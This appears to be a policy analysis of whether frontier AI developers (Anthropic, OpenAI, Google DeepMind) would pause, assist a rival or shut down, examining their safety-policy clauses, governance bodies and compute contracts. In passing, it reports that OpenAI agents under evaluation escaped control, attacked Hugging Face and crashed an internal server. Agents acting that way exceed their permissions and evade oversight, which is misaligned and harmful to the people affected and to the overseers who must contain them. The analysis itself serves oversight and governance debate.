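| **Competitors with strong safety measures.** There is strong evidence that every competitor that has a highly capable model, or soon will, can make a strong argument of this kind | Match or exceed those competitors' overall level of protection, as far as it can tell | Yes, until it has done so |
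| **A competitor with one better safeguard.** There is strong evidence that the safeguard is significantly better than Anthropic's, and Anthropic could introduce it at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match or exceed it | Not necessarily |

When Anthropic is in the lead, its delay can last only while that lead remains significant. Suppose it is five months ahead and considers anything under two months insignificant. If a rival keeps its usual pace, Anthropic's duty to delay ends after about three months, even though the rival's progress has not made Anthropic's model safer. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the leader also waits for its rival, but the two then slow down together. Under Appendix A, Anthropic could return to full speed once the rival had caught up, unless that rival and every other close competitor had strong safeguards.

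The commitment to match safe competitors could put Anthropic at a greater disadvantage, because it might have to pause while they moved ahead. But it applies only if all relevant competitors are safe, so one careless company near the frontier would cancel it. If four rivals each had an independent 80% chance of meeting the standard, the chance that all four did would be only 41%.

The last commitment is the least demanding and probably the one that will apply most often, since it can apply even when no one has a highly capable model. If Google built a better filter against requests for help with weapons, and it cost no more to run than Anthropic's, Anthropic would have to try to match it but could keep releasing models in the meantime. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment because it encourages companies to compete on safety.

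Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of these cases applies, and will have to use its judgement. That is a serious weakness, because companies keep their unreleased models and much of their security secret. It can be hard to find clear evidence that no rival will soon have a similar model, even when that is true. Anthropic could reduce the problem by saying what it will assume when it doesn't know, for example that it is the leader unless a rival shows otherwise.

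### When rivals are close and their safeguards are weak

Appendix A has no commitment for when Anthropic has a highly capable model, a rival has one too or soon will, and the rival can't show that it has contained the risk. This is the kind of race that people worry about most. Anthropic left this case out on purpose because it thinks pausing alone would do more harm than good there.

Two weaker provisions still apply. When it published Version 3.1 in April 2026, Anthropic made clear that it might pause even outside the three cases. In the current wording, it "would strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer. Anthropic doesn't say what would lead it to pause or for how long, and outsiders can't tell how seriously it has considered pausing.

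The other provision sets who must approve the decision to continue. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models. Normally the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve it, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to continue, the board and the Trust must both approve the report.

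When Anthropic judges that the risk from the whole industry is high and relies partly on marginal risk to justify continuing, it must use the report to compare its models and safeguards with its competitors', explain how the comparison affected its decision, set out the benefits of continuing, and describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These rules make it harder for managers to use a careless rival as an excuse without anyone noticing.

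A company that judges the total risk to be low does not need to argue about marginal risk. Anthropic made that judgement about automated research in August, and METR agreed. The judgement may well have been right, but managers who want to avoid a vote by the board and the Trust have a reason to say that the risk is low rather than that it is high and the company adds little to it. The vote could also come late, because Anthropic may start using a new model internally between Risk Reports.

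### Where Anthropic stood in November 2026

When Anthropic announced on November 10 that it had met its threshold for automated research, it wasn't obvious that it had a "highly capable" model. The policy applies that label to a model that crosses the threshold, but the company can also cross it if its overall progress doubles in speed, which is not a property of any single model. Anthropic based the announcement on its expectations for future models, so it seems to expect a highly capable model soon. Having one would satisfy the first half of the condition for "Anthropic in the lead".

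It does not satisfy the second half. OpenAI was level with Anthropic and Google was close behind, so Anthropic could hardly have had clear evidence that neither would soon develop a highly capable model.

Anthropic did not have to match safe competitors either. That duty would apply only if there were strong evidence that OpenAI, and any other company about to reach the threshold, came close to the industry-wide standard that Anthropic won't promise to meet alone. OpenAI had lost control of a large group of agents in July, which was evidence against this. A rival may have had a particular safeguard better than Anthropic's, but Anthropic would only have had to try to match it.

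None of the three cases required Anthropic to delay, but it did. On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had moved the start of its next Claude model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new model to help improve later ones. It wanted the time to strengthen security and alignment, and Amodei said that no specific incident or concern had led to the decision (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

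This delay is good evidence that Anthropic will sometimes slow down when nothing obliges it to. Amodei says the company has done so before, and has at times given up revenue or large parts of its commercial lead. The delay also counts against the idea that delaying alone is never worth it, since Anthropic was level with OpenAI at the time. But nobody could have predicted the delay from Appendix A. A rival deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time, and one voluntary delay is only weak evidence of that.

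### How both companies can keep the promise without delaying

Suppose the invented developers Alder and Birch each promise, "If you can show that your models are safe, I will delay until I can show the same." This simplifies Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors. The table shows what each must do.

| Can Alder show it is safe? | Can Birch show it is safe? | Alder must | Birch must |
|---|---|---|---|
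| Yes | Yes | Carry on | Carry on |
| Yes | No | Carry on | Delay |
| No | Yes | Delay | Carry on |
| No | No | Carry on | Carry on |

In the bottom row, Alder looks for evidence that Birch is safe, finds none and carries on. Birch does the same. A year later, neither has delayed for a day, yet both have kept their promises without lying or looking for a loophole. The promise requires nothing in this row, the most dangerous one, because each company's duty depends on the other being safe first.

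The promise is still useful in the two middle rows. If Alder spends three months on safeguards and can then show that it is safe, Birch must stop until it catches up on safety. If that also takes three months, Alder has lost no ground. A believable promise from Birch therefore reduces what Alder loses by going first. Anthropic's version gives OpenAI much less reason to go first, because OpenAI can't trigger the commitment alone if another close competitor remains unsafe.

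If two companies each promise "I will delay if you delay", both can race without breaking the promise. According to techtrenches.dev's *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, Anthropic said in its June 2026 report *When AI builds itself* that it would pause only if its frontier competitors verifiably did the same. Anthropic did not add this to Appendix A when it revised its policy in July. If OpenAI stopped training, the policy would not require Anthropic to follow unless OpenAI's pause left Anthropic with a clear lead.

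### Clauses at other companies

OpenAI's clause works in the opposite direction from Anthropic's. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it can rigorously confirm that another developer has released a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's, and share information to support the claim that they are stronger.

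Suppose OpenAI's safeguards score 90 out of 100 when a careless rival releases a similar model with safeguards that score 40. The requirement to stay more careful than the rival would allow OpenAI to drop to 41. The requirement not to increase the overall risk is therefore the more important limit, and OpenAI itself judges whether it has met it. The clause resembles the exception in Anthropic's 2024 policy, since both companies started with strict safeguards and could relax them. But OpenAI's conditions are tighter, because Anthropic had not promised to stay more careful than the rival.

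Google DeepMind's clause is the loosest of the three. In the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company describes some measures as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if every relevant developer adopts them. It says its own use of the framework's procedures may depend on whether others adopt similar ones. It doesn't specify what evidence it would need to conclude that others haven't, and it doesn't promise to announce when it is doing less as a result.

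Meta's February 2025 framework has no separate clause about competitors, but the word "uniquely" makes its promise to halt development depend on them anyway.

These clauses could also affect one another. Suppose a careless developer releases a dangerous model and OpenAI lowers its safeguards in response. Anthropic could then no longer assume that all its competitors are safe, so it would not have to match them, and Google DeepMind could point to both companies as a reason to do less. Protection would have fallen across the industry even though each company had followed its own policy. Improvements would spread less easily, because if one company built much better safeguards, Anthropic would have to try to match them, but OpenAI and Google DeepMind have no similar duty in the versions described here.

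### The dispute over Version 3.0

Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise that people had relied on. The formal exception is only a partial defence, because Anthropic's staff had described the pledge as firm. Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher there, once told a critic that the conditions under which Anthropic would pause were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee, has since written that he and many colleagues made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they were, and that this deserves criticism.

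Some people acted on that impression. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, another critic, says that Anthropic's staff used the pledge to dismiss objections, to recruit people worried about safety and to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to regulate. He adds that the whole point of a commitment is to let others rely on it when conditions are bad.

Holden Karnofsky, who made the case for if-then commitments in 2024, led Anthropic's work on Version 3.0. A reader commenting on *responsible scaling policy v3*, his defence of the change, quoted his earlier description of such commitments, which said companies would delay if necessary to get safeguards in place. The reader acknowledged that Karnofsky had also discussed escape clauses, but thought it would be odd if he had meant that companies would delay only when others did too. Karnofsky now argues that companies know too little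 to choose binding commitments well in advance. Mowshowitz says Karnofsky has written down when he would favour a unilateral pause, but the policy itself contains no such list.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version but later viewed it more favourably. They think Anthropic had three options. It could keep the pledge and pause, and so fall behind. It could keep the pledge and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt the company to argue that it was adding little risk even if it wasn't. Or it could drop the pledge, explain why and publish more about its risks. They prefer the last option because they think a promise that a company won't keep is worse than an honest conditional one.

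Their case is strong but incomplete. A false promise to pause could mislead a government into thinking that it didn't need to act, and staff who joined because of it would find out too late. Even Mowshowitz says that Anthropic was right to admit the change before it had to decide whether to pause. He disagrees mainly about the consequences. He thinks that Anthropic, having dropped one commitment when it became inconvenient, should stop using the word and speak only of what it intends to do.

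An honest conditional promise can still be less useful than the pledge people thought they had. Williams and Freund accept that a pause would have been a convincing sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and that admitting to high risk in a report while carrying on would be less convincing. They also worry that other companies will weaken their own commitments and publish nothing extra in return. Chris Painter of METR is concerned that without a clear point at which to stop, danger could build up gradually and never set off an alarm.

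Mowshowitz's most practical objection is that a company could use "you should see the other guy" to excuse almost anything. He promised to admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period and seriously hurt itself by doing so. Its six-week delay comes closer to meeting that condition but probably doesn't count, because it was short and the company kept selling its existing models.

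Appendix A would also be more believable if it were harder for Anthropic to change. The board can approve a new version after consulting the Trust, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish it until the day it takes effect. A rival relying on a commitment could lose it without warning. If Anthropic promised 90 days' notice before weakening any commitment in the appendix, competitors would have time to respond.

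Williams and Freund's three options also leave out smaller promises that Anthropic could keep whatever its competitors did, though Williams and Freund do suggest a few, such as a minimum number of safety staff or a board vote before any release above a certain capability. Anthropic could go further and promise to pause for a fixed period, perhaps six weeks, whenever it crosses a threshold without adequate safeguards. It has just shown that it can withstand a delay that long. Six weeks would not be enough to solve a hard safety problem, but competitors who had promised to delay if Anthropic did would have to stop too.

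## Leaving the race: assisting a rival or closing down

A developer could leave the race instead of just delaying for six weeks, either by using its people and computing power to help a rival or by closing. OpenAI promised in 2018 to help a rival under certain conditions, and in 2026 the writer Michael Dickens argued that one frontier company should close.

### OpenAI's stop-and-assist clause

In its Charter, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development could become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project".

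The idea is that two projects in a close race will both cut corners, while a project whose closest rival has joined it can take its time. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a bigger lead makes the leader more careful, which supports this idea. The promise is also more generous than Anthropic's commitment to match safe competitors, which lets Anthropic keep competing once it is equally safe.

The Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It leaves other important terms open:

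- "Value-aligned" could mean that the project shares OpenAI's mission, or only that OpenAI's leaders approve of the people running it.
- "Close" comes with an example, "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI offers this only as a typical condition and doesn't say who would estimate the chance.
- "Assist" could mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over the whole company.

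OpenAI said it would work out the specifics in "case-by-case agreements". That was reasonable in 2018, when nobody knew who the rivals would be. But it means OpenAI would have to negotiate the terms of its exit during the race it was worried about.

### Whether the promise still stands

The clause once had some contractual force. Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of OpenAI's restructuring, quotes the operating agreement of OpenAI's old for-profit arm, which gave the Charter's principles precedence over any obligation to make a profit. OpenAI's December 2024 proposal for a new structure did not mention the Charter.

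The attorneys general of Delaware and California reviewed OpenAI's recapitalization plan and insisted on keeping the Charter. According to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), the new company must use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI's signed agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) requires the company to publish the Charter and describes its principles as the ones the company will use. A lawyer in the Delaware office called the Charter "one of the key concessions that we got".

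This protects the clause less than it seems to. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points out that the clause doesn't legally bind the company because it isn't in the certificate of incorporation. The California agreement also requires 21 days' notice before the nonprofit that controls OpenAI consents to certain changes, such as a new mission or a new owner. Those changes don't include changes to the Charter, so it is unclear whether OpenAI could rewrite the clause and simply publish the new version.

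On April 26, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), published *Our principles*. The new principles are democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability, and the document mentions neither the Charter nor a duty to stop competing. The closest he comes to such a duty is to say he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but OpenAI would still be in the race afterwards. In June, OpenAI (2026) told policymakers that the five principles guide its work. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on November 30, describes continuing to build smarter AI as imperative and praises competition for driving progress.

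The Charter is probably still formally in force. The California agreement can end only if both sides consent in writing, and a year after the signing, campaigners were still grading the company against it in *OpenAI Report Card*. Altman doesn't withdraw the Charter in his essay, and he promises that OpenAI will be open about when, how and why its operating principles change. If OpenAI has given up the clause, by that standard it should have said so. OpenAI could resolve the doubt with a short statement, but for now a rival would be unwise to rely on a promise that OpenAI's leaders leave out when they list their principles.

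### Had the trigger already been met?

Critics argued in March 2026 that the clause's trigger had already been met, so OpenAI should stop competing. This is right only if a single rival satisfies every term in the clause at once. Anthropic is the most plausible candidate.

The case that AGI is near has become stronger since March. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told investors in October that its models write a large and growing share of its code and increasingly do its research. Two weeks later, the company said it had met its threshold for automated research. But "most economically valuable work" is much broader than AI research, and read literally it includes nursing and construction. Someone who expects automated researchers to solve the rest quickly could reasonably put the chance of AGI within two years above one half, though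 nobody can show that they are right.

The word "success" makes the estimate harder still. Suppose Anthropic has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. If success means building it, the trigger is met. If success means building it without disaster, the answer depends on how dangerous AGI is. Nolan reports that Amodei puts the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. Treating that as the chance that Anthropic's AGI ends in disaster gives

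0.6 × 0.9 = 54% or 0.6 × 0.75 = 45%,

so the trigger would be met at one end of Amodei's range and not at the other.

The argument is weakest on the words "before we do". By November, the two companies' best public models were tied, and OpenAI had a stronger one it hadn't released. A rival that led the public rankings in March might also have lost its lead by summer. The clause doesn't clearly apply to a tie, even though that is the kind of race OpenAI was worried about.

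The remaining conditions are that the rival be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious". In February, Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and lost its federal customers on President Trump's orders. In the same month, it dropped its pledge to pause. An OpenAI executive could cite the refusal as proof that Anthropic has good values, and the dropped pledge as proof that it is no more careful than anyone else. Herbst (2026), in *The Clause That Can't Fire*, argues that the companies race because their leaders distrust one another and each believes he is the one who can be trusted with the technology. If so, OpenAI's leaders are unlikely ever to decide that a rival qualifies.

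The March argument therefore doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise, but it illustrates how hard a breach would be to prove when OpenAI judges every term itself. A stronger clause would name an outside panel to judge whether a rival qualifies and specify what happens when two companies are tied.

### What assisting a rival would take

If OpenAI decided to help Anthropic, OpenAI's Charter would provide almost no guidance on how to do it, and Anthropic would have to agree to the help.

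OpenAI could lend its researchers to Anthropic or release them from their contracts, but it couldn't force them to work there, and some would join Google or start their own companies. Anthropic would also have to decide how many of a competitor's staff to let into its most sensitive work, with little time to vet them.

Computing power would be more useful, but OpenAI has mostly promised to buy it from other companies. Parekh puts its commitments at $750 billion, more than ten times its yearly revenue. Fortune (2025) reported that one contract, for Microsoft's cloud services, was worth $250 billion. If OpenAI stopped selling its products, it would still owe this money, so either Anthropic would have to take over the contracts or the suppliers would have to release OpenAI from them.

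The weights (trained parameters) of OpenAI's models would probably help Anthropic least. They would add little to a company with models just as good, and each extra copy could be stolen. OpenAI's research methods and its records of what went wrong would be worth more. But under the 2025 deal, Microsoft also has rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or the verification of AGI, whichever comes first. An older clause, which would have ended Microsoft's commercial rights once OpenAI reached AGI, seems to have lapsed in April 2026, according to *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026). If Microsoft still has the research rights, it could continue OpenAI's work after OpenAI stops.

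Investors would want something in return. OpenAI was worth $852 billion when it filed confidentially in June to go public, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. Anthropic could pay them in its own shares, but that would make the deal a merger between the two leading developers, which competition authorities would examine closely. Another of the attorneys general's conditions requires the nonprofit to approve any sale of OpenAI's main assets.

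The clause left all of this to later agreements. More importantly, it left out what the rival must do in return. If Anthropic used OpenAI's computing power to train its next model sooner, the race would become more dangerous, as it does in Fudenberg and Koh's model when the leader speeds up. With Google close behind, Anthropic would still be in a race. A better clause would offer help only for safety research, or only if the rival agreed to slow down.

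A much smaller kind of assistance has already proved difficult. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that the two companies had almost agreed to test each other's models. Ehsan's *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (2026) reports that the deal reached the contracts stage before it collapsed. It would not have required either company to give up any business.

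Altman has discussed a more ambitious idea. The Information's *Altman Describes Three Endgames for AI* reports that in October he told employees about three proposals for developing AI safely. One was to merge OpenAI, Anthropic and Google into a single project, according to a Chinese account, 新智元's *奥特曼曝出SI三大终局！最强AI只剩一家，否则熔掉全世界GPU* (2026). A merger of all three would address the problem of Google, which the 2018 clause does not. But Altman was describing ideas the industry had discussed, and OpenAI has not promised to carry out any of them.

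### The case for one company closing

In *A frontier AI company should shut down*, Dickens argues that one company, no matter which, should announce that it is closing because nobody knows how to make powerful AI safe and it refuses to build something that could kill everyone. Companies usually reply that someone else would build it anyway. Dickens thinks this ignores how governments would react if a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars closed over safety concerns. He also notes that at least three companies have said they might prefer to slow down but fear that others would carry on. If one of them stopped, the others would have evidence that coordination was possible.

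Dickens thinks the shutdown would "probably not" lead companies to slow down together or governments to pass sensible laws. He still prefers shutting down to racing ahead with some safety research on the side, which he thinks is even less likely to work.

His concession doesn't defeat the argument, because a long shot can be worth taking. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 20% if every company carries on. If Alder closes and governments respond well, the chance falls to 5%. If nobody responds, it rises to 22%, because the most careful company has gone. With a probability q of a good response, the risk after closing is

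22% − 17q,

where q is a fraction between 0 and 1. Closing then reduces the risk if q is above about 12%. If losing Alder would instead raise the risk to 25%, q would have to be above 25%. These numbers are invented, but they show that the cost of failure matters as much as the chance of success.

### What would be lost

One drawback of leaving the race is losing the company's safety research. Dickens doubts that this research does much to prevent an AI takeover, and suggests that a company could instead spend its whole budget on safety and coordination until the money ran out. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic has $131 billion on hand. That would fund thirteen years of research at $10 billion a year. But Anthropic has committed to spending about $800 billion on computing power, six times its cash, so it would first have to get out of most of those contracts.

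Dickens also says that researchers can learn a great deal from existing models and could arrange access to other companies' new ones. He is right about existing models, at least for studying problems those models already have. But some dangers may appear only in more capable models, and the collapse of the testing deal between OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that a company that has shut down shouldn't count on access to them.

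By closing, the company would also lose its influence. It could no longer set an example for rivals or let outsiders study an advanced developer from the inside, as METR did at Anthropic. It would have only one chance to make its point, and people might misunderstand it. Some readers of Dickens's essay expected the public to conclude that the company had quit because it was losing. Another imagined an unscrupulous rival telling investors that AI was now so powerful that a competitor had shut itself down, and that the rival's own safety methods were better.

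Anthropic is fighting the US government in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk, so one reader worried that its shutdown would look like surrender to the White House. A reader also pointed out that closing might persuade people only if there were other visible signs of danger. The attack on Hugging Face was one such sign, so a company that closed soon after a similar incident would probably be easier to believe.

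The most serious objection is that rivals would absorb the company's staff and chips. Suppose four developers each have 100 researchers working on more capable models. If one closes and 80 of its researchers join the other three, the industry loses only 5% of its researchers while each remaining company grows by 27%, so the leader may well go faster. If instead 80 refuse such work altogether and only 20 join rivals, the industry loses 20% and each rival grows by just 7%. Closing therefore works much better if the staff agree beforehand not to take the same jobs elsewhere. Rotblat's example isn't encouraging, since none of his colleagues followed him out of Los Alamos on moral grounds.

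In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the company's chief executive. One reader claimed that this was an attempt to shut the company down, which failed because Microsoft was ready to hire everyone. The board had not announced a closure, but the episode shows how quickly a large partner can offer jobs to a developer's staff.

The government might also step in. One reader expected it to demand the weights, chips and research for national security, and to pass them to whichever company had the best political connections. Another thought there was about an even chance of this, and doubted that a government project could match the existing companies. Anthropic warns investors about nationalization in its prospectus, the document it must publish before selling shares.

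Many of these drawbacks would be smaller if the company stopped developing new models but stayed open. One reader suggested that Anthropic could stop pretraining new models and only refine its current generation. Another proposed that it work only on making an existing model reliable and well understood. Anthropic could keep its researchers and pay them from sales, and it would have no spare chips for rivals to buy. But its income would shrink as competitors released better models, and within a year customers might be able to download a better open-weight model for free. Halting development could then slowly lead to closure, though the company would have time to see whether any competitor stopped too.

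A company that wants to be able to close has to prepare before it goes public. Dickens believes that Anthropic could legally shut down because it is a public benefit corporation, which must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit, but he is less sure about OpenAI. In a reply to a reader, he suggested that any company about to go public should first put safeguards in place to preserve the option of closing. Both companies have filed to go public, and according to ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), the pressure for profits is likely to test Anthropic's commitment to its purpose. If a prospectus set out the conditions for closing, investors could decide whether to accept them before buying shares.

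## Who can order a stop, and why plans are rare

To close a company or pause its training, someone needs the authority to order it and a plan for when to do so. Anthropic and OpenAI have both set up unusual oversight systems, but neither has published a complete plan for using them.

### How developers' planning scores

In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, seven outside experts graded how nine AI companies handle safety, using 37 indicators in six areas. They drew on public documents, research and news reports up to June 3, plus a survey that only five of the companies answered, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

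| Company | Overall | Safety framework | Existential safety | Governance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | C |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | C- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D- |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

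The grade for existential safety covers a company's strategy for preventing catastrophe, its control of the models it uses internally, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. None of the 37 indicators directly covers when a company would stop, so the grade does not measure exit planning. The closest indicator, under safety frameworks, covers whether a company has measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses. The grades also reflect the judgement of a small panel that included the president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

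By June, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chief executive of Google DeepMind had all said they would support a slowdown or pause under some conditions. In its written findings, the Future of Life Institute noted that each would act only if companies in several countries stopped together on the same verifiable terms, and that none had offered to stop first. They also hadn't defined what would trigger a pause, what would end it or who would judge, all of which a complete plan like Alder's needs. Anthropic and OpenAI have since delayed or paused some of their work, but each decided to do so at the time rather than in advance.

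### Who can block what

The table shows the main bodies at Anthropic and OpenAI. "Known use" means use that has become public.

| Body | What it can block | What it only hears about | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Training and release | | Amodei announced the six-week delay in November 2026 |
| Anthropic's board | Risk Reports that rely heavily on marginal risk; changes to the safety policy | Other Risk Reports, after approval | None against a model |
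| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | The same Risk Reports; the choice of outside reviewers | Other Risk Reports; plans for training and testing | None against a model |
| OpenAI's company board | Management's decisions | Whatever management reports to it | None against a model |
| OpenAI's nonprofit foundation | Mergers, sales of major assets, changes to the mission | Ordinary business decisions | None since the 2025 restructuring |
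| OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee | Releases, and possibly other safety decisions | Incidents, if staff report them | Two formal delays |
| OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of staff | Nothing if the company's leaders overrule it | | None |

### Anthropic's board and Trust

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on training and release in most cases. The policy doesn't specify what happens if they disagree.

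Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the filing for its planned share sale, describes the Trust's trustees as financially disinterested and able to elect and remove a majority of the board. The trustees can't halt a training run themselves. They would have to persuade the directors, or replace them and wait for the new ones to overrule the chief executive. The trustees can also demand an outside review of a Risk Report. Anthropic asks reviewers to comment within 30 days, but the policy doesn't require training to stop in the meantime.

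The founders will be able to resist the Trust. Just before the share sale closes, a company owned by the seven founders will receive one share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the directors the Trust doesn't choose. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. He also thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body.

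This arrangement would protect a pause the founders wanted, because angry shareholders couldn't vote them out, but it would do little to bring about one they opposed. Other employees could raise concerns, since at least 200 of them see each unredacted Risk Report and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. But in most situations where people would want Anthropic to stop, continuing would not breach the policy.

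### OpenAI and the attorneys general

The attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 commitments from OpenAI before they let it restructure in October 2025. One requires its directors to consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and not shareholders' profits when they decide on safety and security. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' profits against the company's public purpose and the people it affects, so on paper OpenAI's directors have less excuse for putting a launch ahead of safety.

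The attorneys general also preserved the Safety and Security Committee, which belongs to the nonprofit and can halt releases. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified in May 2026 that it had formally asked for a delay twice and met no resistance. Other releases had been delayed while the committee waited for information. Not For Private Gain (2026) quotes this testimony in its September review of the commitments. The details are secret, but this record is better than anything public about Anthropic's Trust.

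It is unclear whether the committee can stop training as well as releases, because OpenAI hasn't published the contract that sets out its powers. The review, which Encode helped write, also found weaknesses in several related commitments:

- OpenAI must give the nonprofit the staff and resources it needs. There was no public sign that anyone worked full time on overseeing the company, and the committee's members are part-time.
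- Within a year of the restructuring, a second director besides Kolter must serve only on the nonprofit's board. By September OpenAI had named nobody. Its two newest directors had joined both boards, and each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.
- OpenAI must report publicly each year on its progress towards the mission. It had not yet published the first report.
- OpenAI's leaders must meet the attorneys general regularly. Nothing about these meetings is public.

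The attack on Hugging Face showed that a board's powers may matter little when events move quickly. On June 27, OpenAI's responders linked suspicious agent activity to an evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on July 4, and three days later OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations. OpenAI has not disclosed whether the committee knew about any of this before the attack. A plan that gives only the board the power to stop would not have helped here, because the people watching the agents needed that power.

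OpenAI later paused some training and evaluation as its Astra model approached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. It announced that it had restarted its largest training run on August 28. In September, Not For Private Gain found that OpenAI had rated Astra Critical without adding the necessary safeguards to its Preparedness Framework, which it hadn't updated since April 2025. OpenAI may have specified those safeguards internally, and the restarted run may have been for a different model.

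### Google DeepMind's parent company

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, so its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, answers to the leaders of a company with many other businesses. The Future of Life Institute found it unclear which internal body, if any, could halt a release independently of executives. It recommended that Google DeepMind specify who makes such decisions, appoint an executive risk officer and accept an independent audit.

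A parent company could make a pause easier to afford. Alphabet earns most of its money from advertising and could support an idle laboratory for years, but its executives can also refuse a pause. Hassabis might favour one, as he said in January, but lack the authority to order it, particularly if Google had built its search engine or office software around the next model.

### Computing contracts

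A developer that stops training must still pay for the computing power it has ordered. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic had promised to buy at least $475 billion of cloud computing, much of which it must pay for whether or not it uses the machines. Chip leases brought the total to as much as $750 billion. A week later, Anthropic raised the figure to $895.4 billion in an amended filing, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*.

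Customers have promised Anthropic far less, about $10.8 billion as of June. Most business customers pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice. Anthropic tells investors that it must grow revenue quickly to meet its commitments. OpenAI is in a similar position, with the $750 billion in commitments that Parekh reported.

These contracts are a good argument against a long pause but a weak one against a short pause. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and development, or about $370 million a week. If all of it had stood idle for six weeks, Anthropic would have wasted about $2.2 billion, less than 2% of its $131 billion in cash. It would probably have wasted less, because a company that needs extra machines at short notice could use its idle ones to serve customers. Rijo reports that $5 billion of short-term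 computing power helped push Anthropic into an operating loss in the third quarter.

A pause of several years would be much harder to afford. If the $895 billion fell due evenly over eight years, Anthropic would owe about $112 billion a year. With revenue flat at its third-quarter level of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year, it would be $44 billion short each year before paying for anything else, and its cash would last three years. The real payments are surely less even, but a company that stops growing can't meet commitments on this scale for long.

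Developers could negotiate contracts that allow for a stop. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing power until May 2029, but either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice, according to inter.capital's *Meet the Father of Claude*. If Anthropic gave notice at the start of December 2026, it would owe about $3.75 billion instead of $37.5 billion for the rest of the term.

But SpaceX also owns the AI developer xAI, which could use the returned machines to train its own models. Google, another of Anthropic's suppliers, is an even stronger competitor. A developer that wants to slow the race might therefore do better to keep paying for its machines and use them for safety research.

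### Investors and staff shares

*Anthropic floats a pause on AI development* (Buntz, 2026) reports that Anthropic suggested on June 5 that the world should have the option to slow AI development, shortly after a funding round valued the company at $965 billion. This suggestion commits Anthropic to nothing. It would be harder to get investors to accept an exit strategy, because on Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, the company's core plan is to have AI improve AI, and it expects to lose to rivals if that fails. If Anthropic promised to stop when AI took over its research, it would be telling investors that it might halt just as its business plan began to work.

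The founders' votes will prevent other shareholders from forcing Anthropic to race, but those shareholders can sell their shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that some investors might value the shares less because of the company's public purpose. A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money and would also cost its staff money.

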